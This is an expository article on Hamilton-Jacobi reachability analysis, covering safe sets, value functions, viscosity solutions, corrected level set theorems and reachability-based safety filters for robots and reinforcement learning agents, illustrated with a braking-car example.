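# Hamilton-Jacobi reachability: safe sets in control and reinforcement learning, and their guarantees under model error

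## What it means for a state to be safe

Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability is a control theory method that finds the states from which a moving system can still avoid failure, and the controls that avoid it. It takes a model of how the system moves, the limits on its controls and on outside disturbances, and a definition of failure, and it produces a function of the state whose sign separates the safe states from the rest. The name comes from the partial differential equation that this function satisfies and from the question of which states can reach failure. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and quadrotor control among the method's applications. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys its more recent use in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to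 act by trial and error.

### States, controls and disturbances

The state x is the set of numbers that describes the system at a given moment, such as a robot's position, heading and velocity. The control u is the input that the controller chooses, such as an acceleration or a steering rate, within the limits of the motors and brakes. The disturbance d is an input that the controller does not choose, such as wind or the manoeuvres of another aircraft. The analysis assumes a bound on d and considers the worst case within that bound. As Bansal and colleagues explain, this does not require the wind to react to the pilot. One of the possible disturbances is the worst for the control the pilot has chosen, and a guarantee has to cover it.

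The dynamics f relate the state x, the control u and the disturbance d. In continuous time, ẋ = f(x, u, d) gives the rate at which the state changes. In discrete time, x′ = f(x, u, d) gives the next state. If f does not change too abruptly with x, a starting state and a history of controls and disturbances determine exactly one path through the state space, called the trajectory.

The failure set consists of the states that count as failures in themselves. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) uses air traffic as an example, treating two aircraft as "in collision" once they are within five miles of each other horizontally, the separation required by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The margin function g is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it, so for the aircraft it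 could be the distance between them minus five miles. Every closed failure set has such a function, because the signed distance to the set's edge can serve as g. Since g measures how close the aircraft came, not just whether they came too close, it provides a number that an equation can carry backwards from later states to earlier ones.

Papers use different sign conventions. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses a function h that is positive when the system violates the constraint, so h corresponds to −g. Papers also differ slightly on how to treat the boundary, where g = 0. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) counts it as acceptable because its distance measure already includes some padding around the obstacle. Under the margin function above, the boundary counts as failure, which is stricter.

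### The braking car

A system can have a positive margin now and still be unable to keep it positive. The textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* describes a robotic vehicle 2 metres from a large wall and travelling at 100 km/h. It has not yet hit the wall, but no steering or braking can prevent the collision. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable collision states* defines as one where a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the system follows from there. Mitchell and colleagues note that the region an aircraft must stay out of extends many miles in front of another aircraft but not far behind it, because aircraft always move forward, so distance alone cannot define the region.

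The simplest case that shows the effect is a car driving straight at a wall. Its state has two entries, the distance p to the wall and the speed v towards it. The control u is the car's acceleration, anywhere between −a and a, where a is the greatest braking that the car can manage. There is no disturbance yet. The dynamics are

ṗ = −v,  v̇ = u,  −a ≤ u ≤ a.

The failure set is contact with the wall, p ≤ 0, and the margin is just the distance, g = p.

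Nothing stops the car sooner than full braking, u = −a. Under full braking the speed falls to zero after v/a seconds, and since the average speed over that time is v/2, the car covers v²/(2a) metres on the way. So a car moving towards the wall is safe only if

p > v²/(2a).

If a = 8 m/s² and v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. From 24 metres, it hits the wall at 4 m/s even if the driver brakes as hard as possible from the start. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so doubling the speed to 40 m/s raises it to 100 metres. A car that is standing still or moving away is safe at any positive distance. Derajić works through the same example and draws the boundary of the safe set as a parabola in the plane of p and v. A check of distance alone would count the states between the parabola and the wall as safe, but the car cannot stop in time from any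 of them.

The safe set is the set of states from which the controller can avoid failure whatever the allowed disturbance does. Its complement is the backward reachable tube. Being in the safe set does not guarantee that a driver or learned controller will use the controls that avoid failure. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from an obstacle, is in the safe set, but it has only 5 metres to spare. If the driver does nothing for a quarter of a second, the car reaches the boundary of the set.

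Safety also depends on how far ahead one looks. In its first second of full braking from 20 m/s the car covers 16 metres, so any starting distance beyond 16 metres is safe for one second, even though a car starting at 20 metres crashes shortly afterwards. As the time remaining, τ, grows, the tube expands and the safe set shrinks. For the car at this speed, the safe set stops shrinking at τ = 2.5 seconds, because the car has then stopped and can stay where it is. Engineers often use a finite τ for practical reasons. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses one for road vehicles that is long enough to cover the whole manoeuvre of avoiding an approaching hazard. A finite τ seems reasonable for a car, which can stop, but less obviously so for a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in flight.

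### Summed rewards and worst moments

Reinforcement learning starts from a different kind of objective. At each step a learning program, the agent, observes the state and applies a control (usually called an action), and its environment returns a number, the reward. A rule that maps states to actions is a policy. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead carries the weight γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. The value of a state is the sum that the agent can expect from there. To keep the letter V free for safety, call this value J. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which in the absence of randomness reads

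J(x) = max over u of [ r(x, u) + γ J(x′) ].

The value of a state is the highest achievable sum of the current reward and the discounted value of the next state. Many learning algorithms apply this equation repeatedly as an update until J stops changing.

A sum of rewards can rank a crash above a safe trajectory. Suppose the reward is the margin p, read once a second and not discounted. One car starts 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, coasts for 1.5 seconds and then brakes as hard as it can. It brakes a quarter of a second too late and hits the wall at about 9 m/s, just before the 3-second mark. Its margins are 50, 30, 11 and 0, which add up to 91. A second car stays parked 20 metres from the wall for the same time, and its margins of 20, 20, 20 and 20 add up to 80. The car that crashes therefore gets the higher total. The smallest margin is 0 for the moving car and 20 for the parked one,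 which ranks them correctly. HJ reachability scores every trajectory by its smallest margin, and the value function V is the largest minimum margin that the controller can guarantee.

Safe reinforcement learning usually treats safety separately from reward. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent incurs a cost whenever it violates a constraint, and it maximises reward subject to a limit on the expected total cost. As Li and colleagues point out, this limit applies to an aggregate over starting states and trajectories, so a policy can meet it, and even be optimal under it, while individual trajectories violate the constraint. For example, if a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes in 1% of runs meets the limit. If the cost is also discounted, a late crash counts less than an early one.

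Setting the limit on expected cost to zero rules out violations, except with probability zero, because costs cannot be negative. But the problem then becomes unsolvable if a crash is unavoidable from even one starting state, so such states have to be identified and excluded, which can be done with reachability analysis. Another option is to subtract a large penalty from the reward on failure. Under suitable conditions, a large enough finite penalty makes the best policy safe, but the required size is often impossible to compute in advance.

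Scoring a trajectory only by its worst moment ignores everything else, so a parked car scores well even though it never gets anywhere. Practical methods therefore need a task objective as well as a safety objective. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off. Methods that learn task and safety together have mostly bounded cumulative cost on average, while stricter methods tend to rely on a safe set computed beforehand. Li and colleagues' experiments on simulated quadrotors and a fixed-wing aircraft are consistent with this. The baseline with an average-cost limit allowed more unsafe behaviour, and the earlier reachability-based baselines tended to be more cautious than necessary. Li and colleagues include a strict safety constraint in the mathematical problem, but their trained policies only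 approximate its solution, so they measure the policies' safety by experiment.

### From pursuit games to safe sets

The idea of planning against a worst-case opponent in continuous time goes back to Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation from 1948 to 1954. RAND's work then was largely military, and one problem was how a missile should chase an aircraft. According to *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, a biography in the MacTutor history of mathematics archive, Isaacs realized that he could not answer this without also asking how the aircraft should best evade. His first report on the subject, *Games of Pursuit* (1951), includes a problem in which a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot. The car is faster, and the pedestrian can only hope to hold out until rescue. The set of positions from which the driver can force a capture is now called a backward reachable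 tube.

Isaacs' colleagues found his theory of differential games too hard or not rigorous enough, and a journal rejected his report. Breitner records in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* that Isaacs published the theory only in internal RAND papers until 1965, when his book *Differential Games* appeared. The theory's central equation, Isaacs' equation, is a Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Bernhard (2013) explains in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* that several of its difficulties were resolved only later, with a new notion of what counts as a solution, the viscosity solution.

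Viability theory, which dates from the 1970s and grew out of questions in biology and economics as well as engineering, arrived at much the same sets. Given an environment that a system must not leave, the viability kernel is the set of states from which the system can stay inside forever. If the environment is everything outside the failure set and there is no disturbance, the viability kernel is the safe set for unlimited time. For the car, it is the region beyond the braking parabola, together with the states in which the car stands still or moves away.

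Most later work builds on the formulation in a 2005 paper by Mitchell and colleagues. They proved that the solution of a time-dependent Hamilton-Jacobi equation gives the backward reachable tube, and they released software that computes it. They call the tube the backward reachable set, but later authors, including Bansal and colleagues, reserve "set" for states that lead to failure exactly at the end of the period and "tube" for states that lead to failure at any moment within it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that viability methods covered some problems their formulation did not, and had numerical schemes whose errors were guaranteed to fall on a chosen side. Their own formulation gave a continuous function over the whole state space, with information on both sides of the boundary. A controller can use this function to measure how close a safe state is to becoming unsafe while there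 is still time to act.

*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) found that the theorem lacks an assumption, a convexity condition on the velocities that the disturbance can produce. Without it, a state where the value is exactly zero may be either safe or unsafe. Claire Tomlin is an author of both papers, and the newer one says the gap is of no immediate concern to practitioners.

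### Three errors to keep apart

All of this assumes that the inputs are correct and the computation is exact. Shih, Meier and Rai observe in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* that engineers often compute safe sets in advance as if they knew the dynamics perfectly, and that under uncertainty such a set becomes inaccurate on the robot. A computed safe set can also be wrong for other reasons. These kinds of error need very different remedies, so it helps to name them separately.

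Approximation error is the difference between the computed value function and the exact one for the same model. It comes from a coarse grid or an imperfectly trained neural network. If a network places the car's boundary at 23 metres instead of 25, a car 24 metres out gets a positive value but still crashes. This state is false-safe, meaning that the computed function marks it as safe although no control avoids failure from it. Derajić notes that near the boundary even a small error in the value can flip its sign. In principle, one can check for approximation error without testing a real car, because the model defines the exact answer.

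Model error is a difference between the nominal model used in the computation and the true system. For example, the real brakes may be weaker than the 8 m/s² assumed in the model. The car can then crash even if the computation is flawless. A finer grid or a longer training run doesn't correct this, because it only makes the solution for the nominal model more precise. Only data from the real system can show whether it moves as the model does.

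The failure set can also be wrong. Suppose a trailer stands 3 metres in front of the wall and is missing from the map. The brakes perform as modelled and the boundary is correct for the wall, but a car that starts braking 25 metres from the wall is only 22 metres from the trailer, and hits it at about 7 m/s. Sensors cause some errors of this kind. Others come from designers who left out something that people would regard as a failure, such as stopping a few centimetres from a pedestrian. A better solver or more accurate brake measurements won't fix these errors, because they arise when g doesn't describe the harm people wanted to avoid.

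The three can be hard to tell apart from the outside, since each may lead to a collision from a state with a positive value. One can also mask another. If a network places the boundary a few metres too far from the wall, the extra distance would make up for slightly weak brakes, and a test drive would not reveal either problem.

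## The value function and the safe set it defines

The value function V scores how close a trajectory comes to failure, such as a car hitting a wall. This replaces a yes-or-no outcome with a quantity that changes gradually from one state to the next, which is needed to write an equation. Bansal and colleagues describe this as turning a "game of kind", which one side wins or loses, into a "game of degree", which ends with a score.

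Fix a starting state x, a time remaining τ, a control signal u(·) and a disturbance signal d(·), where the dot means a choice of input for every moment of the period. The dynamics then produce a single trajectory ξ, with ξ(s) the state after s seconds. Its score is the smallest margin along the way:

min over s in [0, τ] of g(ξ(s)).

The score is positive exactly when the trajectory stays out of the failure set for the whole period. The car 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s scores 5 if it brakes fully immediately and 0 if it first coasts for a quarter of a second. The score has the units of g, and using 2p instead of p as the margin would double every score without changing its sign.

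The controller picks u(·) to raise the score, and the analysis assumes the disturbance that lowers it most. The value function is the result:

V(x, τ) = inf over δ, sup over u(·), min over s in [0, τ] of g(ξ(s)),  where d(·) = δ[u(·)].

Here δ is a strategy, a rule that assigns a disturbance signal to every control signal. The symbols inf and sup mean the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound. Unlike a minimum or a maximum, either may be a limit that no single choice attains, which complicates the case V = 0 later.

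### Who chooses first

Each strategy δ must be non-anticipative, meaning that if two control signals agree up to time s, the disturbances δ assigns to them also agree up to time s. The disturbance at any moment can therefore depend on current and past controls, but not on future ones.

Mitchell and colleagues compare this rule with three alternatives. In an open-loop game, both sides commit to whole signals at the start, which does not describe a vehicle with a feedback controller. An anticipative strategy could depend on future controls, which no real disturbance can do. State feedback, where each side reacts only to the current state, fits real vehicles best but is harder to turn into a differential equation. A non-anticipative strategy gives the disturbance all the information it would have under state feedback, plus the current control. The resulting V is never higher than the value under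 state feedback, so any error makes the backward reachable tube too large, which is cautious. Since δ comes first in the definition, the controller chooses u(·) knowing how the disturbance would reply to each signal.

The order in which the two inputs are chosen matters when they interact. Take ẋ = u·d, where each input is either −1 or +1, and let x ≤ 0 be failure. If d may depend on the current u, then d = −u pushes x down at speed 1 whatever the controller does. If u may depend on the current d, the controller can make x rise at speed 1. *HJ-Gauss* (2026), a paper on computing V by random sampling, distinguishes a lower and an upper value for such cases, each with its own equation.

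In many vehicle models, the dynamics are the sum of one term that depends on the control and another that depends on the disturbance. The best control is then the same whatever the disturbance does, and the two values are equal. This property is called Isaacs' condition, and Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) rely on it in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. Carnegie Mellon's Intent Lab notes on its website that in this case the optimal control is equivalent to state feedback.

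### From a short step to an equation

Suppose we cut the period after h seconds. The smallest margin over the whole period is then the smaller of two numbers, the smallest margin in the first h seconds and the smallest margin afterwards. What remains after h seconds is the same problem again, starting from ξ(h) with τ − h seconds left, so

V(x, τ) = inf over δ, sup over u(·) of min{ smallest g in the first h seconds, V(ξ(h), τ − h) }.

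This is the dynamic programming principle. *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) proves it with the signs reversed. With a fixed step h, the principle leads to the discrete-time updates used in reinforcement learning.

In continuous time, h shrinks towards zero. The smallest margin during the step approaches g(x), and wherever V is differentiable,

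V(ξ(h), τ − h) ≈ V(x, τ) + h [ ∇V · f(x, u, d) − ∂V/∂τ ].

The gradient ∇V lists the partial derivatives of V with respect to each entry of the state. Its product with f is the rate at which V changes because the state moves, and the term −∂V/∂τ accounts for the time used up. Choosing the inputs for each side turns the first term into the Hamiltonian,

H(x, ∇V) = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

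Putting this into the dynamic programming principle gives V = min{ g, V + h(H − ∂V/∂τ) }. Subtract V from both sides. The factor h is positive, so dropping it does not affect whether the smaller of the two terms is zero. Reversing the signs then gives

max{ ∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V), V − g } = 0,  with V = g at τ = 0.

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality. At every state, neither term can be positive and at least one must be zero. Suppose both sides play optimally. Where V = g, the margin never falls below its current value. Where V < g, the margin reaches its minimum later, and the other term must be zero. Then ∂V/∂τ = H, which means that V stays constant along the trajectory until the margin reaches that minimum.

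Mitchell and colleagues' 2005 theorem uses a different form, ∂V/∂τ = min{0, H(x, ∇V)}. Their proof starts from a game that scores only the final state, so a controller could enter the failure set and leave it before time ran out. To prevent this, they let the disturbance slow or freeze the motion by multiplying f by any factor between 0 and 1. The disturbance picks 0 when H is positive and 1 when H is negative, which turns H into min{0, H}. V starts at g and never rises as τ grows, because the right-hand side is never positive.

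The value function also supplies the control. Where the gradient exists, the optimal safe control is the u that attains the maximum in H:

u*(x, τ) = argmax over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

If several controls tie for best, the controller can use any of them. With a fixed time limit, the best control depends on the time remaining as well as the state, so the controller must either track the time remaining or use a value function that no longer changes with τ.

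### Checking the car by hand

For the car, ṗ = −v and v̇ = u, with u between −a and a. There is no disturbance, so the Hamiltonian is

H = −v ∂V/∂p + a |∂V/∂v|.

In the long-horizon limit V stops changing with τ, and the equation becomes max{ −H, V − g } = 0. The candidate for a car moving towards the wall is its distance minus its stopping distance,

V = p − v²/(2a)  for v > 0.

When the car is approaching (v > 0), V = p − v²/(2a). Its derivatives are ∂V/∂p = 1 and ∂V/∂v = −v/a, so H = −v + a(v/a) = 0. The other term, V − g = −v²/(2a), is negative, so the larger of the two is zero, as the equation requires. When the car is stopped or moving away (v ≤ 0), V = p, so V − g = 0 and H = −v ≥ 0, and the equation holds again. The formula p − v²/(2a) would fail for a car moving away because both terms would be negative.

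For v > 0, the control that maximises ∇V · f = −v − (v/a)u is u = −a, full braking. For v ≤ 0, the derivative of V with respect to speed is zero, so every control gives the same value of ∇V · f, and a car reversing away from the wall does not need to brake yet.

With a shorter horizon, τ < v/a, the car has no time to stop, and the value is its distance after τ seconds of full braking:

V = p − vτ + aτ²/2.

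Here ∂V/∂τ = −v + aτ. The gradient is (1, −τ), so H = −v + aτ as well. At τ = v/a, the formula for V equals p − v²/(2a). For a = 8 m/s² and v = 20 m/s, the long-horizon value at a distance of 24 metres is −1.

The same formula can account for a bounded disturbance, such as an unknown slope that adds anything between −b and b to the acceleration, with b smaller than a. The worst slope reduces the braking deceleration from a to a − b, so the value becomes V = p − v²/(2(a − b)) for v > 0. If b = 1 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 28.6 metres to stop instead of 25.

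### Kinks and viscosity solutions

The car's value function is smooth because its pieces meet with matching slopes, but many value functions have kinks. A robot that can stand still between walls at x = −1 and x = 1 has V = g = 1 − |x|, which peaks at x = 0, where its slope is undefined. Kinks also form when two escape routes are equally good, such as when an aircraft could pass an obstacle on either side. Mitchell (2004) tested a solver on examples where kinks form and the solution is known, in *Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets*.

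At a kink ∇V does not exist, so the equation has no ordinary meaning there. Under the usual conditions V cannot change faster than some fixed rate, so it has a gradient almost everywhere. Requiring the equation to hold only where the gradient exists is too weak to single out the right solution.

To see why, imagine a trolley rolling towards a long straight wall at 1 m/s. It has no brakes and can only move sideways, parallel to the wall, at up to 1 m/s. With p its distance and y its sideways position, ṗ = −1, ẏ = u and g = p. Moving sideways does not help, so the true value is V = p − τ. Now consider

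W = p − min{τ, |y|}.

W equals g at τ = 0 and never exceeds g. Where |y| > τ, it equals the true value. Where |y| < τ, W = p − |y| does not change with τ, and H = −1 + 1 = 0, so the equation holds there too. The equation fails in the ordinary sense only on the line y = 0 and the lines |y| = τ, where W has kinks. Yet at y = 0, W = p for every τ, so W marks a trolley there as safe forever when it is certain to hit the wall. Testing the equation at randomly chosen states would almost never reveal this error, because the lines have no area.

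A viscosity solution must also pass a test at the kinks. The test replaces V and its derivatives with those of a smooth function φ that touches V at a point. If φ touches V from above, the left side of the equation must be at most zero. If φ touches V from below, the left side must be at least zero. A continuous function that passes both tests at every point is a viscosity solution, and where V is smooth the tests reduce to the ordinary equation. The false solution W fails at y = 0, where φ = p touches it from above with ∂φ/∂τ = 0 and H = −1, so ∂φ/∂τ − H = 1 > 0.

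*Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert, 2025) connects reachability with control barrier functions, another kind of safety certificate. It points out that even the overall sign of the equation matters, because multiplying the equation by −1 swaps the "at most" and "at least" tests, which can let in the wrong kinks and reject the right ones.

Margellos and Lygeros prove that V is the only viscosity solution with the right starting values, assuming the functions describing the task are bounded and do not change too abruptly. To show that V passes the tests, they suppose it fails one by some amount θ. Over a short step h, one side could then shift the value by about θh more than dynamic programming allows, which is a contradiction. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) proves uniqueness for margins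 that only need to be continuous, including margins for moving obstacles.

### When the sign of V gives the safe set

Solving the equation gives V, but a further theorem has to connect the sign of V to safety. The cases V > 0 and V < 0 follow directly from the definition. If V > 0, then for every disturbance strategy there is a control signal with a positive score, so the state is safe. If V < 0, some disturbance strategy makes every control signal fail. If V = 0, the disturbance may be able to force contact, or only near misses that are arbitrarily close.

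Hirsch and colleagues, in their 2026 update to the level set theorems, give conditions that settle the third case for a finite horizon. Besides the usual regularity of the dynamics, they require two things:

- The failure set must be closed, meaning that it includes its own edge.
- For each state and control, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set. If two velocities are possible, so is every velocity on the straight line between them.

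Under these conditions, the safe set is exactly the set where V > 0, and the backward reachable tube is the set where V ≤ 0. The second condition holds if d enters the dynamics linearly and ranges over a convex set, such as all wind speeds between −5 and 5 m/s. The theorem also requires a bounded score, which is harmless because capping a margin far from zero does not change its sign.

Their counterexample shows what goes wrong without convexity. In the notation used here, a point moves in the plane with

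ẋ₁ = u + d,  ẋ₂ = 1.

The control u can take any value between −1 and 1, but the disturbance d can only be −1 or +1. The failure set is the single point (0, 0). The system starts at (0, −τ) with τ seconds remaining. Since x₂ reaches zero exactly at the end, the system enters the failure set only if x₁ is also zero then.

The disturbance can hold d fixed for short intervals of length η, choosing the sign at the start of each interval that pushes x₁ back towards zero. Since x₁ moves at a speed of at most 2, it never gets further than 2η from zero. By making η small, the disturbance can bring the score arbitrarily close to zero, so V = 0.

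But the controller can always escape. Under any non-anticipative strategy, the reply to u = 0 is always −1 or +1, so x₁ cannot stay at zero and must be nonzero at some time s₀. If x₁ is positive at s₀, the controller plays u = 0 until s₀ and u = +1 from then on. The control is unchanged up to s₀, so the reply is too, and x₁ is still positive at s₀. After that, ẋ₁ = 1 + d cannot be negative, so x₁ stays positive and the state misses the failure set. If x₁ is negative at s₀, the controller plays −1 instead of +1. The starting state is therefore safe even though V = 0, while the point (0, 0), which also has V = 0, is already in the failure set.

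If d can now take every value between −1 and 1, the disturbance can be d = −u, which keeps x₁ at zero and forces contact, so the starting state becomes unsafe. The Hamiltonian is still the same in both versions because the largest value of u and the most harmful value of d cancel, leaving H = ∂V/∂x₂. The two systems therefore have the same equation and the same V but different safe sets, and even an exact solution could not distinguish them at V = 0.

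Convexity solves this problem by making d = 0 available. Very fast switching between −1 and +1 approaches the motion produced by d = 0, so the limit of ever closer misses is itself a motion that the disturbance can produce. Closedness ensures that the limit of failing trajectories also fails. Hirsch and colleagues use these two facts to show that some disturbance strategy attains the infimum. Margellos and Lygeros give no such argument when they link the sign of V to the set it describes. They infer from an infimum of at most zero that some strategy achieves it, and this inference fails in the counterexample.

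Even without the missing condition, every state with V > 0 is safe, and designers rely on this guarantee. Treating V = 0 as unsafe may exclude a few safe boundary states, but it does not admit any unsafe ones. Some papers count V = 0 as safe. Fisac and colleagues do so using a closed set of permitted states, but the corrected theorem does not support this reading. The choice makes little difference in practice because numerical errors usually create more uncertainty about the boundary than the choice does.

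The method can also determine whether the controller can reach a target. If r is positive inside the target and each trajectory is scored by its largest r, the equation becomes min{ ∂V/∂τ − H, V − r } = 0. In a reach-avoid task, the system must reach the target and stay out of the failure set until it does. The combined equation is max{ V − g, min{ ∂V/∂τ − H, V − r } } = 0, with V = min{g, r} at τ = 0. Margellos and Lygeros use a reach-avoid formulation for two aircraft that must meet scheduled windows in space and time while avoiding each other in wind. Mballo, Lee and Tomlin (2025), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems*, extend it to limits that a vehicle may exceed for a budgeted total time, such as recommended battery levels. The target in these tasks should be open, meaning that it excludes its boundary, because the disturbance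 can sometimes keep the system from touching a closed target even though V = 0. Value functions for separate tasks do not always combine simply. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues give an example in which the disturbance can block either of two goals alone but cannot stop the controller from achieving at least one of them.

### Unlimited time and controlled invariance

A state that is safe for a limited time may lead to one that is not, as with a car 20 metres from the wall and driving towards it at 20 m/s. Keeping a system safe indefinitely requires a set of states that it never has to leave. A set is controlled invariant if the controller can keep the state inside it forever under any allowed disturbance.

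A longer horizon τ only adds moments to the minimum, so V can only fall or stay the same as τ grows. If g is bounded below, V approaches a limit V(x). Fisac and colleagues use this limit to identify the safe set for unlimited time, which is the largest controlled invariant set that avoids failure. They also prove, more generally, that every set V ≥ α with α ≥ 0 is controlled invariant. Once ∂V/∂τ = 0, the equation requires H ≥ 0, so at each state some control keeps V from falling. Applying that control whenever V reaches α keeps the state in the set. The disturbance bound therefore only has to be correct along the boundary V = α, and the guarantee can hold even if the bound is wrong elsewhere.

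The set V ≥ 5 contains the states from which the car can stop with at least 5 metres to spare. At 30 metres and 20 m/s, V is exactly 5. After a second of full braking, the car is 14 metres away at 12 m/s, and V is still 14 − 144/16 = 5, because full braking reduces the remaining distance and the stopping distance at the same rate.

This result also needs care at the boundary. *Viscosity CBFs* gives an example with a disc-shaped safe region, where x₁ stays fixed and ẋ₂ = u, with u limited to −1 or +1. From the point (1, 0) on the edge, staying in the disc would require u = 0, which is not available. Switching quickly between the two controls keeps the state arbitrarily close to the disc but cannot keep it inside. With the margin g = 1 − x₁² − x₂², the same happens on the edge of every smaller disc V ≥ α, down to α = 1, where the disc is the single point at the centre. The sets V > α are still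 controlled invariant. Allowing every u between −1 and 1 removes the problem.

The limit can also lose the smoothness that V has for finite τ, which the proof by Fisac and colleagues assumes. Consider a pencil balanced on its tip, modelled near the upright position by ẋ = x, with no control and a failure set |x| ≥ 1. Over a finite horizon τ, the pencil is safe if |x| < e^(−τ). In the limit, only x = 0 is safe, so V is positive there and negative everywhere else. A limit of zero can also leave it unclear whether a state ever fails. If ẋ = −x and the failure set is x ≤ 0, a state that starts at x = 1 approaches zero but never reaches it. Its value is e^(−τ), which is positive for every finite τ but zero in the limit.

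Solving the long-horizon equation directly is also difficult because it can have several solutions. If g never falls below −10, the constant V = −10 satisfies max{ −H, V − g } = 0 everywhere, even though it marks every state as unsafe. Following the equation forward from V = g at τ = 0 avoids this problem. Discounting later margins also avoids it, and *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) proves that the discounted equation has a unique viscosity solution.

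## From the value function to a safety filter

A safety filter sits between a task controller and the system. It passes safe inputs through and replaces unsafe ones. The task controller can be a route planner, a human driver, or a reinforcement learning agent that is still trying out actions. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) notes that an action that breaks no rule now can still make failure unavoidable later. The filter therefore monitors V and not just the margin g, because V falls to zero while there is still just enough time to act.

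### Switching at the boundary

Let u_task be the control that the task controller proposes, V the long-horizon value function, u* the safe control obtained from its gradient, and α a small positive number. The simplest filter is

u = u_task(x) if V(x) > α,  u = u*(x) if V(x) ≤ α.

Engineers call this a least-restrictive filter because the task controller can apply any input until the state reaches the boundary. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) writes the rule with α = 0. With that value the car brakes slightly too late, because full braking from V = 0 stops it exactly at the wall, which counts as contact. With α = 0.5, a car travelling at 20 m/s starts to brake 25.5 metres from the wall and stops half a metre short of it.

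Suppose that V is exact and differentiable, the model is exact, and the filter monitors the state continuously. Then a state that starts with V above α never drops below it. To see this, suppose V is below α at some time t₂. V changes continuously along the trajectory, so there is a last time t₁ before t₂ at which V = α. Between t₁ and t₂ the filter applies u*. The long-horizon equation requires H ≥ 0 at every state, so

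dV/dt = ∇V · f(x, u*, d) ≥ H ≥ 0

for every allowed disturbance d. V cannot have fallen between t₁ and t₂, which contradicts the assumption. Since g ≥ V ≥ α > 0, the state never enters the failure set.

The proof holds for any u_task, so the filter can work with an untrained agent. The agent must record the control that the system actually received, or it will attribute the effects of the filter's action to its own. The guarantee covers only the agent and the filter together, so it no longer holds if someone removes the filter after training.

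The proof assumes that V has a gradient, but V has none at a kink, such as where a robot heading straight for an obstacle could escape equally well to either side. Borquez and colleagues simulated this case and found that using the slope from either side of the kink steered the robot clear of the obstacle.

### The cost of checking at intervals

A real filter checks the state at intervals and holds the control constant in between. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and α is close to zero. A car moving at 20 m/s, 25.5 metres from the wall, has V = 0.5, so the filter lets it coast. At the next check the car is 23.5 metres away and V is −1.5, so even with full braking it hits the wall at almost 5 m/s.

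If the car coasts, it covers 2 metres in the 0.1 seconds between checks, so the filter needs about 2 metres of extra room. If the task controller instead accelerates at 8 m/s², the car gets 2.04 metres closer and its speed rises to 20.8 m/s, which adds another 2.04 metres to its stopping distance. The filter then needs about 4 metres.

One remedy is to raise α. Borquez and colleagues did this on a small wheeled robot, switching at V = 0.05. A single threshold suits some states better than others, though, because the same car at 5 m/s needs only about 1.1 metres of extra room. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, computes the extra room separately for each state. The method starts from V and lets the control and the disturbance both lower it as much as they can for one interval Δt:

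max{ ∂V₁/∂τ − min over u and d of ∇V₁ · f, V₁ − V } = 0,  with V₁ = V at τ = 0.

If V₁ is positive at τ = Δt, the task controller cannot bring the state into the backward reachable tube before the next check. For an approaching car, V₁ = V − 2vΔt − aΔt², which gives the 4 metres above.

Borquez tested the method on a simulated robot that moves at 0.3 m/s and must cross an enclosure with four round obstacles. The task controller ignored the obstacles, and the filter used the exact dynamics. For each of four intervals between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds, the simulation ran 100 times with each boundary. The ordinary boundary gave between 5 and 11 collision-free runs per 100, and the expanded boundary gave between 67 and 86.

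The collisions contradict the paper's proof that the expanded boundary guarantees safety. The proof shows that the filter switches to the safe control in time, but it relies on a continuous-time result to show that this control then keeps the robot out of the tube. The filter instead holds the control constant for a whole interval, and the best turn at the start of an interval may not be the best at its end. Borquez attributes the remaining failures to this mismatch. Grid error may also have contributed, since the robot's median penetration into the obstacles was less than the 2-centimetre grid spacing.

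Oddly, the expanded boundary did worst at the shortest interval. According to Borquez, this is probably because a longer interval produces a larger margin. The task controller was not adversarial, so it rarely used the whole margin, and the unused part compensated for other errors.

### Limiting how fast the value may fall

A filter can also intervene gradually. At each moment it picks the control closest to u_task among those that satisfy

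min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) ≥ −κV(x).

The left side is the rate at which V changes under the worst disturbance. The constant κ, in units of 1/second, limits how fast V may fall relative to its current size. It is often written γ, but it is not a discount factor. Under this constraint V·e^(κt) never decreases, so V(t) ≥ V(0)e^(−κt), and V stays positive if it starts positive.

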